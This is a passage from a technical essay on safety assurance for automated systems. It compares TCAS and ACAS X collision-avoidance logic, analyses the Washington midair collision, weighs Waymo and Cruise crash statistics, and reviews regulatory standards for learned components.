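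Planning therefore avoids the shortage of failure examples, but engineers must justify the model. They can sometimes split a rare event into parts that are easier to measure. If, in the model, the vessel ruptures when the relief valve sticks (one chance in 100) and the cooling recovers too late (one in 10), the probability of a rupture is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Engineers can test valves hundreds of times on a bench without rupturing anything. The calculated probability is correct only if the two faults are independent and the vessel can't rupture in any other way.

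### From hand-written rules to a table

Regulators worldwide require TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, on large commercial aircraft. The current version, TCAS II, gives traffic advisories, which warn pilots about a nearby aircraft, and resolution advisories, which tell them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

TCAS estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed. Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds. TCAS evaluates possible resolution advisories when this time falls below a threshold and the aircraft are also likely to be too close vertically. The threshold ranges from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude. TCAS then projects what would happen if its own aircraft climbed or descended while the other flew straight on.

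Many further rules deal with exceptions. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) say in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* that the justification for some of these rules has been lost. A correction to one part of the logic had caused unexpected changes elsewhere. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that the latest revision of TCAS took nearly six years, although it made only a few changes. Researchers tried a planner mainly because these rules were hard to maintain.

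Kochenderfer and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a simplified encounter between two aircraft. The state had five variables: the difference in altitude, the time to closest approach, the vertical speed of each aircraft, and any advice already given, including a countdown of the pilot's five-second response time. The first four variables had 21 values each and the last had 11, for a total of 21⁴ × 11, or about 2.14 million states. A desktop computer solved the problem within seconds. Each extra variable with 21 values would multiply the number of states by 21, so the method suits problems that a few variables can describe.

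They gave a collision a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.1, so an alert is worth giving only if it lowers the chance of collision by more than 0.1. If an alert cuts the chance from 0.30 to 0.15, the expected penalty is 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25 with the alert and 0.30 without it, so alerting is better. If it cuts the chance only from 0.95 to 0.90, the expected penalty is 1.00 with the alert and 0.95 without it, so not alerting is better.

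As a result, the planner gave no advice when two aircraft were at nearly the same altitude and only seconds apart. With the pilot assumed to take five seconds to respond, an alert could no longer help, so the planner avoided the penalty for giving one. Kochenderfer and colleagues point out that a model in which some pilots respond at once might produce advice right up to the last second. Whether the system warns pilots at all can therefore depend on the reaction times assumed in the model.

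A planner also has to act on uncertain measurements. ACAS X assigns a weight to each possible state and calculates the weighted average penalty for each action. For the vessel, suppose the readings leave an 80 per cent chance that the pressure is high and a 20 per cent chance that it is very high. The average penalty for running on is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 280, so the planner does not trip the vessel. It would do so if the chance of very high pressure exceeded 44 per cent.

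### Nine rounds of tuning

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on ACAS X in 2009. The version for large airliners, ACAS Xa, gives largely the same kinds of advice as TCAS II, but looks it up in a calculated table once a second.

To test safety, Holland and colleagues used an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come close to each other. Its developers built it from nine months of US radar recordings. Such a model includes, for example, how likely an aircraft is to climb or turn at a given altitude. It can generate millions of dangerous encounters from the abundant radar data on ordinary flight.

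The developers tuned the cost function themselves. Over fifteen months, they simulated each version of ACAS X, looked for behaviour that pilots or controllers would dislike, changed the costs and recalculated the table. They examined hundreds of encounters by hand. In one, the first version reversed its advice between climbing and descending ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The developers raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of a second reversal infinite.

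| Compared with TCAS | Early versions of ACAS X | Ninth version |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals of advice | Nearly five times as many | 65 to 68% fewer |
| Advice to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Advice to climb or descend | More | 28% fewer |
| All alerts | Fewer | 50 to 59% fewer |

(The ranges reflect inconsistencies in the paper. For all alerts, the abstract and the summary table give a cut of 59 per cent, but the text gives 50. For reversals, the summary table gives 65 per cent and the text 68.)

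The first version's faults came from omissions in its cost function. A planner minimises only the costs it is given, so people had to discover by trial and error what pilots find acceptable. Because needless alerts are common, they had records of more than 100,000 real TCAS encounters to work with, mostly from routine operations.

The standard measure of safety is the risk ratio, which is the chance of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the chance without it. A near mid-air collision means two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Holland and colleagues estimated a risk ratio of 3.60 per cent for TCAS and 1.48 per cent for ACAS X. For every 1,000 near mid-air collisions without a system, there would be about 36 with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X.

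These totals include near-collisions that the system caused by moving an aircraft into danger. Near-collisions of this kind fell from 1.62 to 0.81 per cent, and those the system failed to prevent fell from 1.90 to 0.67 per cent.

A developer who repeatedly adjusts a system against the same simulations may end up with one that does well only in them. That is unlikely to explain the whole safety gain, because all nine versions, including the first, had a substantially lower risk ratio than TCAS. But the estimates depend on the simulations' assumptions about altimeters and pilots, and simulating millions of encounters cannot correct errors in those assumptions.

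### Altimeter errors and pilots who do not respond

Stroeve tested those assumptions with artificial encounters in which both aircraft had the same system. He simulated most encounters 20 times, with different sensor errors or pilot responses each time.

Validation studies usually simulate an encounter once with accurate altimeters, then add a random error to the final vertical separation. But an altimeter error during the encounter can also change the collision avoidance system's advice. In one of Stroeve's examples, two runs of TCAS II began with the same flight paths and differed only in their sensor errors. The aircraft ended 1,380 feet apart vertically in one run and 53 feet apart in the other.

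Adding the error afterwards therefore tends to underestimate the risk. In encounters with turns or changes of vertical speed, the usual estimates were 5 to 8 per cent too low for TCAS II and 9 to 39 per cent too low for ACAS Xa. Stroeve suggests two possible explanations, which he did not test. Developers may have tuned ACAS Xa using estimates with this bias. Its table may also fit conditions without sensor errors too closely, while the more general rules of TCAS II may tolerate such errors better.

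How pilots responded made a much larger difference. The table shows the number of near-collisions with a system for every 1,000 without one. In the last two columns, each pilot had a one-in-ten chance of ignoring all advice, and the pilots who didn't ignore it had varying reaction times.

| Type of encounter | TCAS II, both respond | ACAS Xa, both respond | TCAS II, some ignore advice | ACAS Xa, some ignore advice |
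|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 0.001 | 0 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| Turns | 2.1 | 0.05 | 13.4 | 11.9 |
| Changes of vertical speed | 1.8 | 1.6 | 16.3 | 15.4 |
| Both turns and changes | 3.9 | 3.4 | 19.5 | 21.1 |

Simple arithmetic explains most of the increase. If both pilots ignore the advice, the near-collision happens as it would have without a system. With independent pilots, that occurs in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of encounters, or 10 in every 1,000. In straight flight with ACAS Xa, 2.24 in 1,000 near-collisions remain when only one pilot responds, which happens 18 per cent of the time. The expected total is

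0.18 × 2.24 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.4 per 1,000,

close to the 10.3 in the simulation. Validation studies usually combine the results for two responding pilots and for one, which leaves out the case where both ignore the advice. With a 90 per cent response rate, that method would give 0.1 × 2.24, or about 0.2 per 1,000.

The true response rate is uncertain. Stroeve cites a pilot survey that suggests crews do not follow about 11 per cent of resolution advisories, and US radar data in which they followed only 62 per cent of advisories to climb or descend. The most common reason pilots gave in the survey for not following an advisory was that the crew could see the other aircraft. Since most TCAS alerts occur in normal operations, pilots may respond more often when a collision is imminent than these figures suggest. ACAS Xa could have a further safety benefit if fewer needless alerts made pilots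 trust the system more, but a simulation with a fixed response rate cannot measure that benefit.

Stroeve's comparison also has limits. He used a development version of ACAS Xa without its satellite-based position data, placed every encounter at about 12,000 feet, and did not try to match how often each kind occurs in real airspace. He draws no final conclusion about which system is better. He cites a 2022 European validation study that found ACAS Xa 16 to 24 per cent safer than TCAS II when pilots follow the advice, and 47 per cent safer when one pilot does not. These gains are smaller than the 59 per cent reduction in risk that Holland and colleagues found.

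### Searching for failures in the planned system

Developers cannot tell from an average risk which encounters still end badly. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that searches for these encounters. In the simulator, random numbers determined how the pilots flew, and the program chose those numbers at each step. It used Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from computer Go, which tries many sequences and explores the promising ones further.

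A sequence scored well if it brought the aircraft close together through likely manoeuvres. The score included the sum of the logarithms of the steps' probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Without this term, the program could have produced a near-collision by making pilots fly in ways they almost never do.

The program found near-collisions from 18 per cent of the starting positions with two aircraft and 25 per cent of those with three. These percentages measure how often a deliberate search for near-collisions succeeded and are not failure rates. Lee and colleagues also compared the systems in 1.5 million randomly generated encounters in which both aircraft were equipped. The risk ratio was 0.28 per cent for ACAS X and 0.8 per cent for TCAS.

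Many of the two-aircraft failures involved a delay in the pilot's response. In one, ACAS X told an aircraft to climb while it was above the other, but the two crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The aircraft therefore began its climb from below, with too little time left to reverse the advice. Other failures occurred after an aircraft turned sharply or a pilot accelerated the wrong way before obeying. The simulation left out the influence of earlier traffic advisories, which might have discouraged some of these manoeuvres.

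With three aircraft, the program found cases where ACAS X gave all of them the same climb rate to follow. They complied, gained no vertical separation and converged. The cause was the messages that aircraft exchange to avoid choosing the same direction. Each message coordinates only two aircraft, so an aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. By Lee and colleagues' measure of likelihood, one such failure was nearly six billion times as likely as a failure in which one aircraft was trapped between the other two, one above and one below. The ACAS X team already knew of the problem. A better table alone would not fix it, because the pairwise messages are a separate part of the design.

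Lee and colleagues also mention that Jeannin, Ghorbal and others analysed ACAS X with an automated theorem prover. They established conditions under which advice is safe, then checked the table against them and found counterexamples, which are states where the table's advice broke those conditions. This kind of proof can reveal a bad entry before a simulation reaches it. However, Lee and colleagues caution that methods that examine a system's internal workings generally need a simplified version of the system. A counterexample shows that the advice is unsafe under the proof's assumptions, but developers still have to find out whether it matters in flight.

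### The Washington collision and a rule outside the plan

On 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines jet and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, later simulated what newer equipment would have done.

The jet carried TCAS II. Wagner (2026) told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. They never received a resolution advisory, because TCAS suppresses these below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. TCAS worked as designed. Its designers had chosen these limits to reduce nuisance alerts, although the limits also removed protection near the ground.

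In the simulation, ACAS Xa issued its traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier than TCAS II. That would have given the crew about 28 seconds' warning, but pilots are instructed not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. ACAS Xa would not have issued a resolution advisory (an instruction to climb or descend) either, because it has the same altitude limits for these as TCAS II.

When the investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet, the simulated risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90 per cent. They also simulated equipping the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a rotorcraft version still in development. That cut the risk by more than half without changing the jet's limits.

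(A news release, NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, says a system that receives other aircraft's satellite-based position reports could have given a first alert 59 seconds before the collision. That does not match the 28 seconds implied by Wagner's figures, and the two may refer to different equipment or kinds of alert.)

In this accident, the altitude limit mattered more than the quality of the planning. A planner can find that an advisory would almost certainly prevent a collision, but the advisory has no effect if another rule suppresses it. A plant would have the same problem if its operators disabled automatic trips during start-up because the readings were noisy. The planner might calculate a 50 per cent chance of rupture, an expected penalty of 500,000 units, and still be unable to trigger a trip with a penalty of 500.

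Designers could instead raise the penalty for alerts near the ground and let the planner calculate when to alert. Suppose the penalty for an alert is 0.1 at cruising altitude and 0.4 near the ground, and the penalty for a collision is still 1. The planner would then ignore most minor threats on approach, but it would alert if that cut the chance of collision from 0.6 to 0.1.

That solution relies on an accurate model of flight near the ground, where a needless manoeuvre can be dangerous. A fixed limit is easier to check and does not depend on the model. But a badly set rule that suppresses the protective action causes missed trips, which may stay hidden until an accident, whereas a badly set shield that forces the action usually causes false trips, which people notice.

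In a letter of 17 February, NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry a collision avoidance system, and to have existing ones refitted with it. It also asked the FAA to evaluate whether lower limits are feasible, and to require them if the evaluation finds them safe. The reduction of more than 90 per cent is a strong reason to do the evaluation, which also has to count the extra alerts during normal landings.

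### Planning during operation and learning the model

ACAS X can store its advice in a table in advance because a few variables describe an encounter, but a plant with forty readings has too many states for that. Predictive control instead plans while the system runs. At each step, the controller uses a model to predict the results of several sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the best sequence, measures the result and plans again. For the vessel, it might compare cooling settings over the next 30 minutes and repeat the comparison every minute.

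Planning this way involves only the states that the system could reach from its present one. In their simplified aircraft problem, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that this reduced the number of states from 2.14 million to about 839,000 on average. Discarding actions that could not be the best reduced it further, to about 475,000. However, this kind of planning requires much more computation while decisions are pending, and it covers only a limited time ahead. If a blocked coolant line takes 45 minutes to rupture the vessel, a 30-minute plan will not account for the rupture. Engineers can add a penalty for ending the 30 minutes in a dangerous state, but they then have to know which states are dangerous.

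Engineers who cannot write the model might learn it from data, producing a learned world model. Failure examples would again be scarce, but the model could still help if physical relationships, such as the one between cooling flow and temperature, are the same in emergencies as in normal operation. Where they change, the planner would rely on predictions that no data support. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues, which learned its transition probabilities, exceeded its risk limit on the simplified aircraft task partly because it had too little data.

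Planning can also make a model's errors worse, because the planner picks the action with the lowest estimated penalty. Suppose ten actions all have a true penalty of 500, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 100. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 346, so the planner will underestimate the penalty of its chosen action by about 154 on average, even though the model's estimate for each action is right on average.

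Kochenderfer and colleagues doubt that a system that keeps changing with experience suits a safety-critical role that needs standards and certification. They suggest that developers could learn a policy off-line, freeze it and test it as they would a policy computed by dynamic programming. Engineers could take the same precaution with a learned model, then check it against recorded disturbances as they would a simulator.

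## Accidents, operating records and what regulators accept

Driverless taxis are the largest public trial of trained software in emergencies. They carry passengers through ordinary traffic with nobody at the wheel, and they rely on learned components, at least for recognising what their cameras and other sensors pick up. Pedestrians step out in front of them and other drivers run red lights, including in situations that engineers may not have simulated. Waymo publishes its mileage in enough detail for researchers to calculate its crash rate per mile. Other American operators publish little or no such data, so most of the evidence concerns Waymo.

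### An outside count of Waymo's crashes

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, is the latest comparison by researchers outside the company. Until 2025, operators of driverless cars had to tell the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about any physical contact, however slight, whereas human drivers report only some of their crashes to the police. To make the two kinds of report comparable, the researchers read the written account of each incident between July 2021 and December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They counted every "maybe" as a yes.

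Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 per million, leaving out freeways, where Waymo did not yet run cars without drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). For crashes that injured somebody, it was 81 per cent lower (68 to 89 per cent). Seven more Waymo crashes had an unknown level of injury. If all seven injured somebody, that rate would still be 72 per cent lower.

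The result depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as a crash. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in the sample, of which the researchers excluded 308. Counting all 372 would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308. In NHTSA's data, 16 per cent of the excluded incidents across all operators had some police involvement. Adding back the same share of Waymo's excluded incidents would raise its rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44 per cent below the human rate.

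The comparison is only partly independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo.

### What five times the mileage adds

By June 2026 the fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, according to the company's safety data page. Waymo compares its crashes there with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. (The counts in the first three rows below follow from the percentages and differences on the page.)

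| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injury, in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injury, in a crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injury, in a crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

With only three serious crashes, chance could have noticeably affected the estimate. If we treat the human figure as exact, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, and even 85 per cent would be a large improvement.

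The extra miles matter most for people outside cars. In the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues examined, one police-reportable crash involved a pedestrian and three involved cyclists. Waymo's rate of pedestrian crashes could have been anywhere from 97 per cent below the human rate to 69 per cent above it. For cyclists, the best estimate was 19 per cent above the human rate. Those figures could not show whether the cars protected cyclists better than human drivers do. Waymo's later count suggests that they do, but it covers only crashes with injuries and relies on the company's own benchmark.

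Small samples can mislead, as the Austin results show. In the outside study, Waymo's crash rate there was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes. Waymo now reports 84 per cent fewer crashes with injuries over the 21 million miles its fleet has driven in the city.

Deaths are still too rare to judge separately, as Waymo itself says, so it groups them with serious injuries. In the outside study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate that would produce about six over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had been involved in one or none, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because the probability of so few at the human rate is below 2 per cent. The probability of two or fewer is 6 per cent, so with two, chance would be a plausible explanation. The actual evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because the human figure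 includes faster roads, where crashes are deadlier. A fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with a limit above 45 mph, compared with none of Waymo's.

A count of deaths is also a poor measure of how the car responded. *Data*, an Arizona news article on Waymo's record, describes the one death in federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where a passing car hit him and drove off.

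### Empty seats and easier streets

A robotaxi has no driver who could be injured, and it often carries no passengers. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars they studied were empty when they crashed. Fewer people in the cars means fewer injuries, even if the software drives no better than a person.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the size of this effect across all operators of automated driving systems (ADS). Somebody was hurt in 14 per cent of the driverless crashes in which the car was empty, 44 per cent of those in which it was occupied, and 66 per cent of crashes involving human drivers. Leaving out the empty cars narrowed the gap in severity between driverless and human crashes by about 42 per cent.

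This correction removes only part of the safety gain. In the outside study, 15 of the 33 occupied Waymo cars were in crashes that caused or may have caused an injury. If the same share had applied to all 64 cars, there would have been about 29 such crashes, or 0.58 per million miles, which is about 66 per cent below the human rate for such crashes. The calculation assumes that occupied and empty cars travel on similar roads at similar times, which Jang warns may be false. But the airbag figures support it, because airbags deploy whether or not anybody is in the seat, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is the same as its reduction in crashes with injuries.

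The human benchmark is also uncertain. About 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, its 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent. The human rates for airbag deployments and serious injuries aren't adjusted, so if some of those crashes also go unreported, the table understates Waymo's advantage.

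Differences in the kind of street are harder to correct for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the outside study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates by speed limit because they had no mileage figures for each limit. Waymo's adjustment for location removes part of the difference, but not the effect of the time of day. Both records include almost no snow.

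The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis would make its current traffic safer, but it is a low standard for a machine that cannot get drunk or be distracted by a phone. Teoh and colleagues caution that a fleet that beats this benchmark is not necessarily safe.

### Fewer emergencies or better responses

A crash rate depends on how often a car meets an emergency and how often it then fails to avoid a crash. A robotaxi that keeps a longer gap and obeys the speed limit will meet fewer emergencies. It could have a quarter of the human crash rate because it meets a quarter as many emergencies and handles them no better than people do. It could also have that rate because it meets half as many emergencies and is half as likely to crash in each one. The mileage figures are the same in both cases, so they do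 not provide a PFD.

Rear-end crashes help a little to distinguish the two. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often per mile than human drivers did, but other drivers hit them from behind only 40 per cent less often. Among the more serious rear-end crashes of all driverless operators, Jang found that the robotaxi was struck about eight times for every time it struck another vehicle. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. The software is evidently good at not hitting the vehicle in front, the emergency that the retrained model in the driving experiments learned to handle. But a long following distance would have the same effect as fast braking. A robotaxi that brakes abruptly would also be struck more often, which would exaggerate the contrast.

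The closest thing to a PFD in Waymo's material comes from a simulation. The company reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The first result shows that the software does not create these emergencies. The second implies a miss rate of 18 per cent in emergencies that somebody else creates, which would be too high even for SIL 1. Some of those crashes may have been unavoidable, and the rate also depends on how accurately the simulation reproduced them.

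Waymo's good safety record belongs to the whole system, not just its trained networks. The cars can request information from a remote employee about a confusing scene, and the company restricts where they drive. The record is evidence that engineers can build a safe service with learned components. It does not show how much of the safety comes from training, and it would not apply to a network moved to another system.

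It also pools many versions of the software. Suppose a new version drives 20 million miles before the next one replaces it. At Waymo's average rate, it would be expected to have 0.2 serious-injury crashes. A version five times as dangerous would be expected to have 1.1, with about a one-in-three chance of having none. Serious crashes alone are therefore too rare to show in time that an update has made the cars worse. Waymo relies on tests before release to detect this, and treats the road record as a later check on whether those tests work.

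### The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the car had accurately detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle. But the car classified the collision as a side impact and responded by pulling over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that kept the car moving: it failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misjudged which part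 of the car had hit her, and got its own position wrong. The two accounts are compatible if the car tracked her correctly until about the moment of impact and then lost track of her.

These findings show what the software got wrong, but not how Cruise's developers built the parts involved. The fault may have been in a trained network, in hand-written logic that interpreted the network's output, or in both, so the accident shouldn't be counted as a failure of training. Pulling over looks like a hand-written rule, which would have been sensible after a minor side impact.

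The rule did not allow enough for the chance that the classification was wrong. Stopping in a traffic lane does little harm compared with dragging a person. If dragging is 10,000 times as harmful, a car should pull over only when it is more than 99.99 per cent sure that nobody is underneath. This is the same break-even calculation as for the pressure vessel, and it requires a probability, which a classifier that outputs only its most likely answer does not provide.

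According to Exponent's report, a human driver would have done better. A driver who has just hit someone knows to stay put without having practised it.

Cruise's handling of the accident was a separate, human failure. Cruise says the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The investigation that Cruise commissioned produced a 109-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, much of it about who knew what and who told whom, and 86 pages by Exponent on the technical cause (Koopman, 2024). Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company then cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

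Nobody could have foreseen this accident from a fleet average, because it involved a rare event, in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian under the car, and then a response that made the result worse. Cruise also did not publish enough mileage for outsiders to calculate its crash rate, so they cannot tell whether the 41 police-reportable crashes of its driverless cars that Teoh and colleagues counted were many or few for the distance driven.

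### Reports that operators write themselves

Regulators and researchers depend on operators to describe their own crashes, and those descriptions can mislead without being false. Jang had a language model read the accounts that operators file with NHTSA, and compared its answers with separate fields in the same files that record facts such as which part of each car made contact. In 26 crashes, the contact fields showed that the automated car had struck the other party. The model identified only seven of these from the written accounts, even though Jang had instructed it to go by the contact geometry. Jang attributes the misses to the model drifting towards the operator's framing of the crash.

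Operators also leave things out of their written accounts. Among crashes in which the files named a police agency, the model classified 46 per cent as too minor to report because the accounts often did not mention the police. Teoh and colleagues read many of the same accounts themselves and made some use of the other fields, but these omissions could still have led them to leave out crashes that belonged in the count.

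Other fields are also easy to misread. Towing usually indicates serious damage, but operators of automated cars send a tow truck for any car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. The files list 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects driverless crashes by searching for "none" therefore gets 456 crashes between 2021 and 2024, of which 455 are Waymo's.

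### Failures that crash counts leave out

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stopped in the streets near dark traffic lights. Waymo said that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and that the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. By that account, the bottleneck was a human procedure designed for occasional requests. The stoppage was also a common mode failure, because a single cause stopped many cars at once.

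A robotaxi stopped in the road is like a false trip. It rarely hurts anyone, so it does not appear in injury tables, but it can block an ambulance. A fair test of a fleet would therefore also count the hours its cars spend blocking the road. Waymo does count any crash in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars.

Cars can also break a safety rule many times before anyone gets hurt. Waymo recalled its software in late 2025 because its cars had driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off. The recall alone does not show whether the fault was in a learned or a hand-written part of the software. The rule against passing a school bus that is showing its stop sign is easy to write down, but a car can follow it only if it recognises the bus and the sign.

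In May 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities because it needed to improve how its cars handled construction sites. *Data* notes that federal records listed no Waymo incident at a freeway construction site in Phoenix, so the company had apparently found the weakness some other way before it narrowed the operational domain. Engineers hope to do the same with any rare hazard. Operators have an advantage here over the designers of a reactor trip, who cannot keep the reactor out of difficult conditions for a few months.

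The National Transportation Safety Board has also opened an investigation into why a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

### What regulators and standards ask for

American road regulators rely heavily on evidence from cars already in service. NHTSA collects crash reports and can require corrective action, and California can withdraw a permit, as it did with Cruise. This works because traffic produces evidence quickly. Human drivers would have had about 203 police-reported crashes over the 50 million miles in the outside study. The pressure vessel would take 2,030 years to produce 203 demands on its trip, and a working trip would handle most of them without incident.

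Standards for plants therefore require most of the evidence before installation. On Lundteigen's reading, the current edition of IEC 61508 does not permit artificial intelligence in safety functions. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, is less restrictive. It puts a technology in Class I if engineers can assess it under existing safety standards, in Class II if they can identify additional methods that would make up for what those standards lack, and in Class III if no known method can yet qualify it. A few learned thresholds that an engineer can read might fall into Class I, while a large network that interprets forty readings would need a convincing case to reach Class II. A technical report imposes no requirements, so a plant owner cannot use it alone to justify a learned trip.

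The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a non-binding joint paper on AI in 2024 that does not ban learned components. They ask developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much the system can do without a person. By these criteria, a program that helps an engineer search maintenance records needs far less evidence than one that could trip a reactor or prevent it from tripping.

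In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued a concept paper with guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, leaving more autonomous systems for later. The agency asks for "learning assurance", which includes evidence about the training data and the model's performance on data not used in training. A learned system that advises a pilot could satisfy this guidance, but one that took control in an emergency, with nobody able to overrule it, would be outside its scope.

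The National Academies committee expects that learned perception will never be perfect and says designers must plan the rest of the system accordingly. It points out that formal methods for neural networks cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large models, so engineers have to rely on testing. They also need to organise their evidence, and the committee cites UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example of how to build a safety case. In a safety case, the developer supports each safety claim with evidence and reasoning that others can examine. Waymo says it prepares one before it releases a new configuration.

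The committee also requires developers to keep collecting data on new kinds of object, retraining the perception software and adjusting the controls, because such objects keep appearing on open roads even inside the operational domain. This is hard to reconcile with testing, since each round of retraining weakens the evidence from earlier tests. A plant changes slowly, so its designers can avoid the conflict by freezing the policy. A robotaxi company cannot freeze its software for long, because new vehicles and road layouts will appear, so it needs tests that it can repeat for every version.

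Regulators let Waymo's cars operate even though their record is far from the 10⁻⁹ target that the committee contrasts with an error rate of 5 per cent. At about 0.011 serious-injury crashes per million miles and an assumed speed of 20 miles an hour, the fleet has one such crash every 4.5 million hours, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. Regulators accept this because the rate for human drivers, on Waymo's benchmark, is about 20 times as high. The 10⁻⁹ target comes from fields such as aviation, where existing systems are already extremely reliable.

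### What caution costs

If the existing protection is poor, keeping a better system out also leads to deaths. Waymo cites modelling by RAND in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the outside study supports the basic point. Human drivers had 1.49 crashes with injuries per million miles and Waymo's cars had 0.28. At those rates, every billion miles driven by people instead of Waymo's cars on the same streets would add about 1,200 such crashes.

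The argument depends on robotaxis replacing human driving. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit. Waymo replies that crashes would increase only if total mileage rose by more than 80 per cent, but this understates its case. If a robotaxi mile carries a fifth of the risk of a human mile, crashes would increase only if robotaxis drove more than five miles for each human mile they replaced.

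The case for early deployment also relies on averages, and Waymo's average does not carry over to other companies. In the autumn of 2023, a regulator could not have learned from Waymo's figures how a Cruise car would respond with a pedestrian underneath it.

At a chemical plant, how much harm waiting does depends on what the trained system would replace. Replacing a well-maintained SIL 3 trip could prevent very little harm. An operator who has to diagnose a developing fault from forty readings provides much weaker protection, missing one demand in ten on HSE's assumption. A trained warning that caught half of the emergencies the operator would have missed would be useless as a trip, but adding it to the operator would cut the PFD from 0.1 to 0.05. If the operator stops watching the readings and acts only when the warning sounds, and the warning catches only half of all emergencies, the PFD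 rises to at least 0.5.
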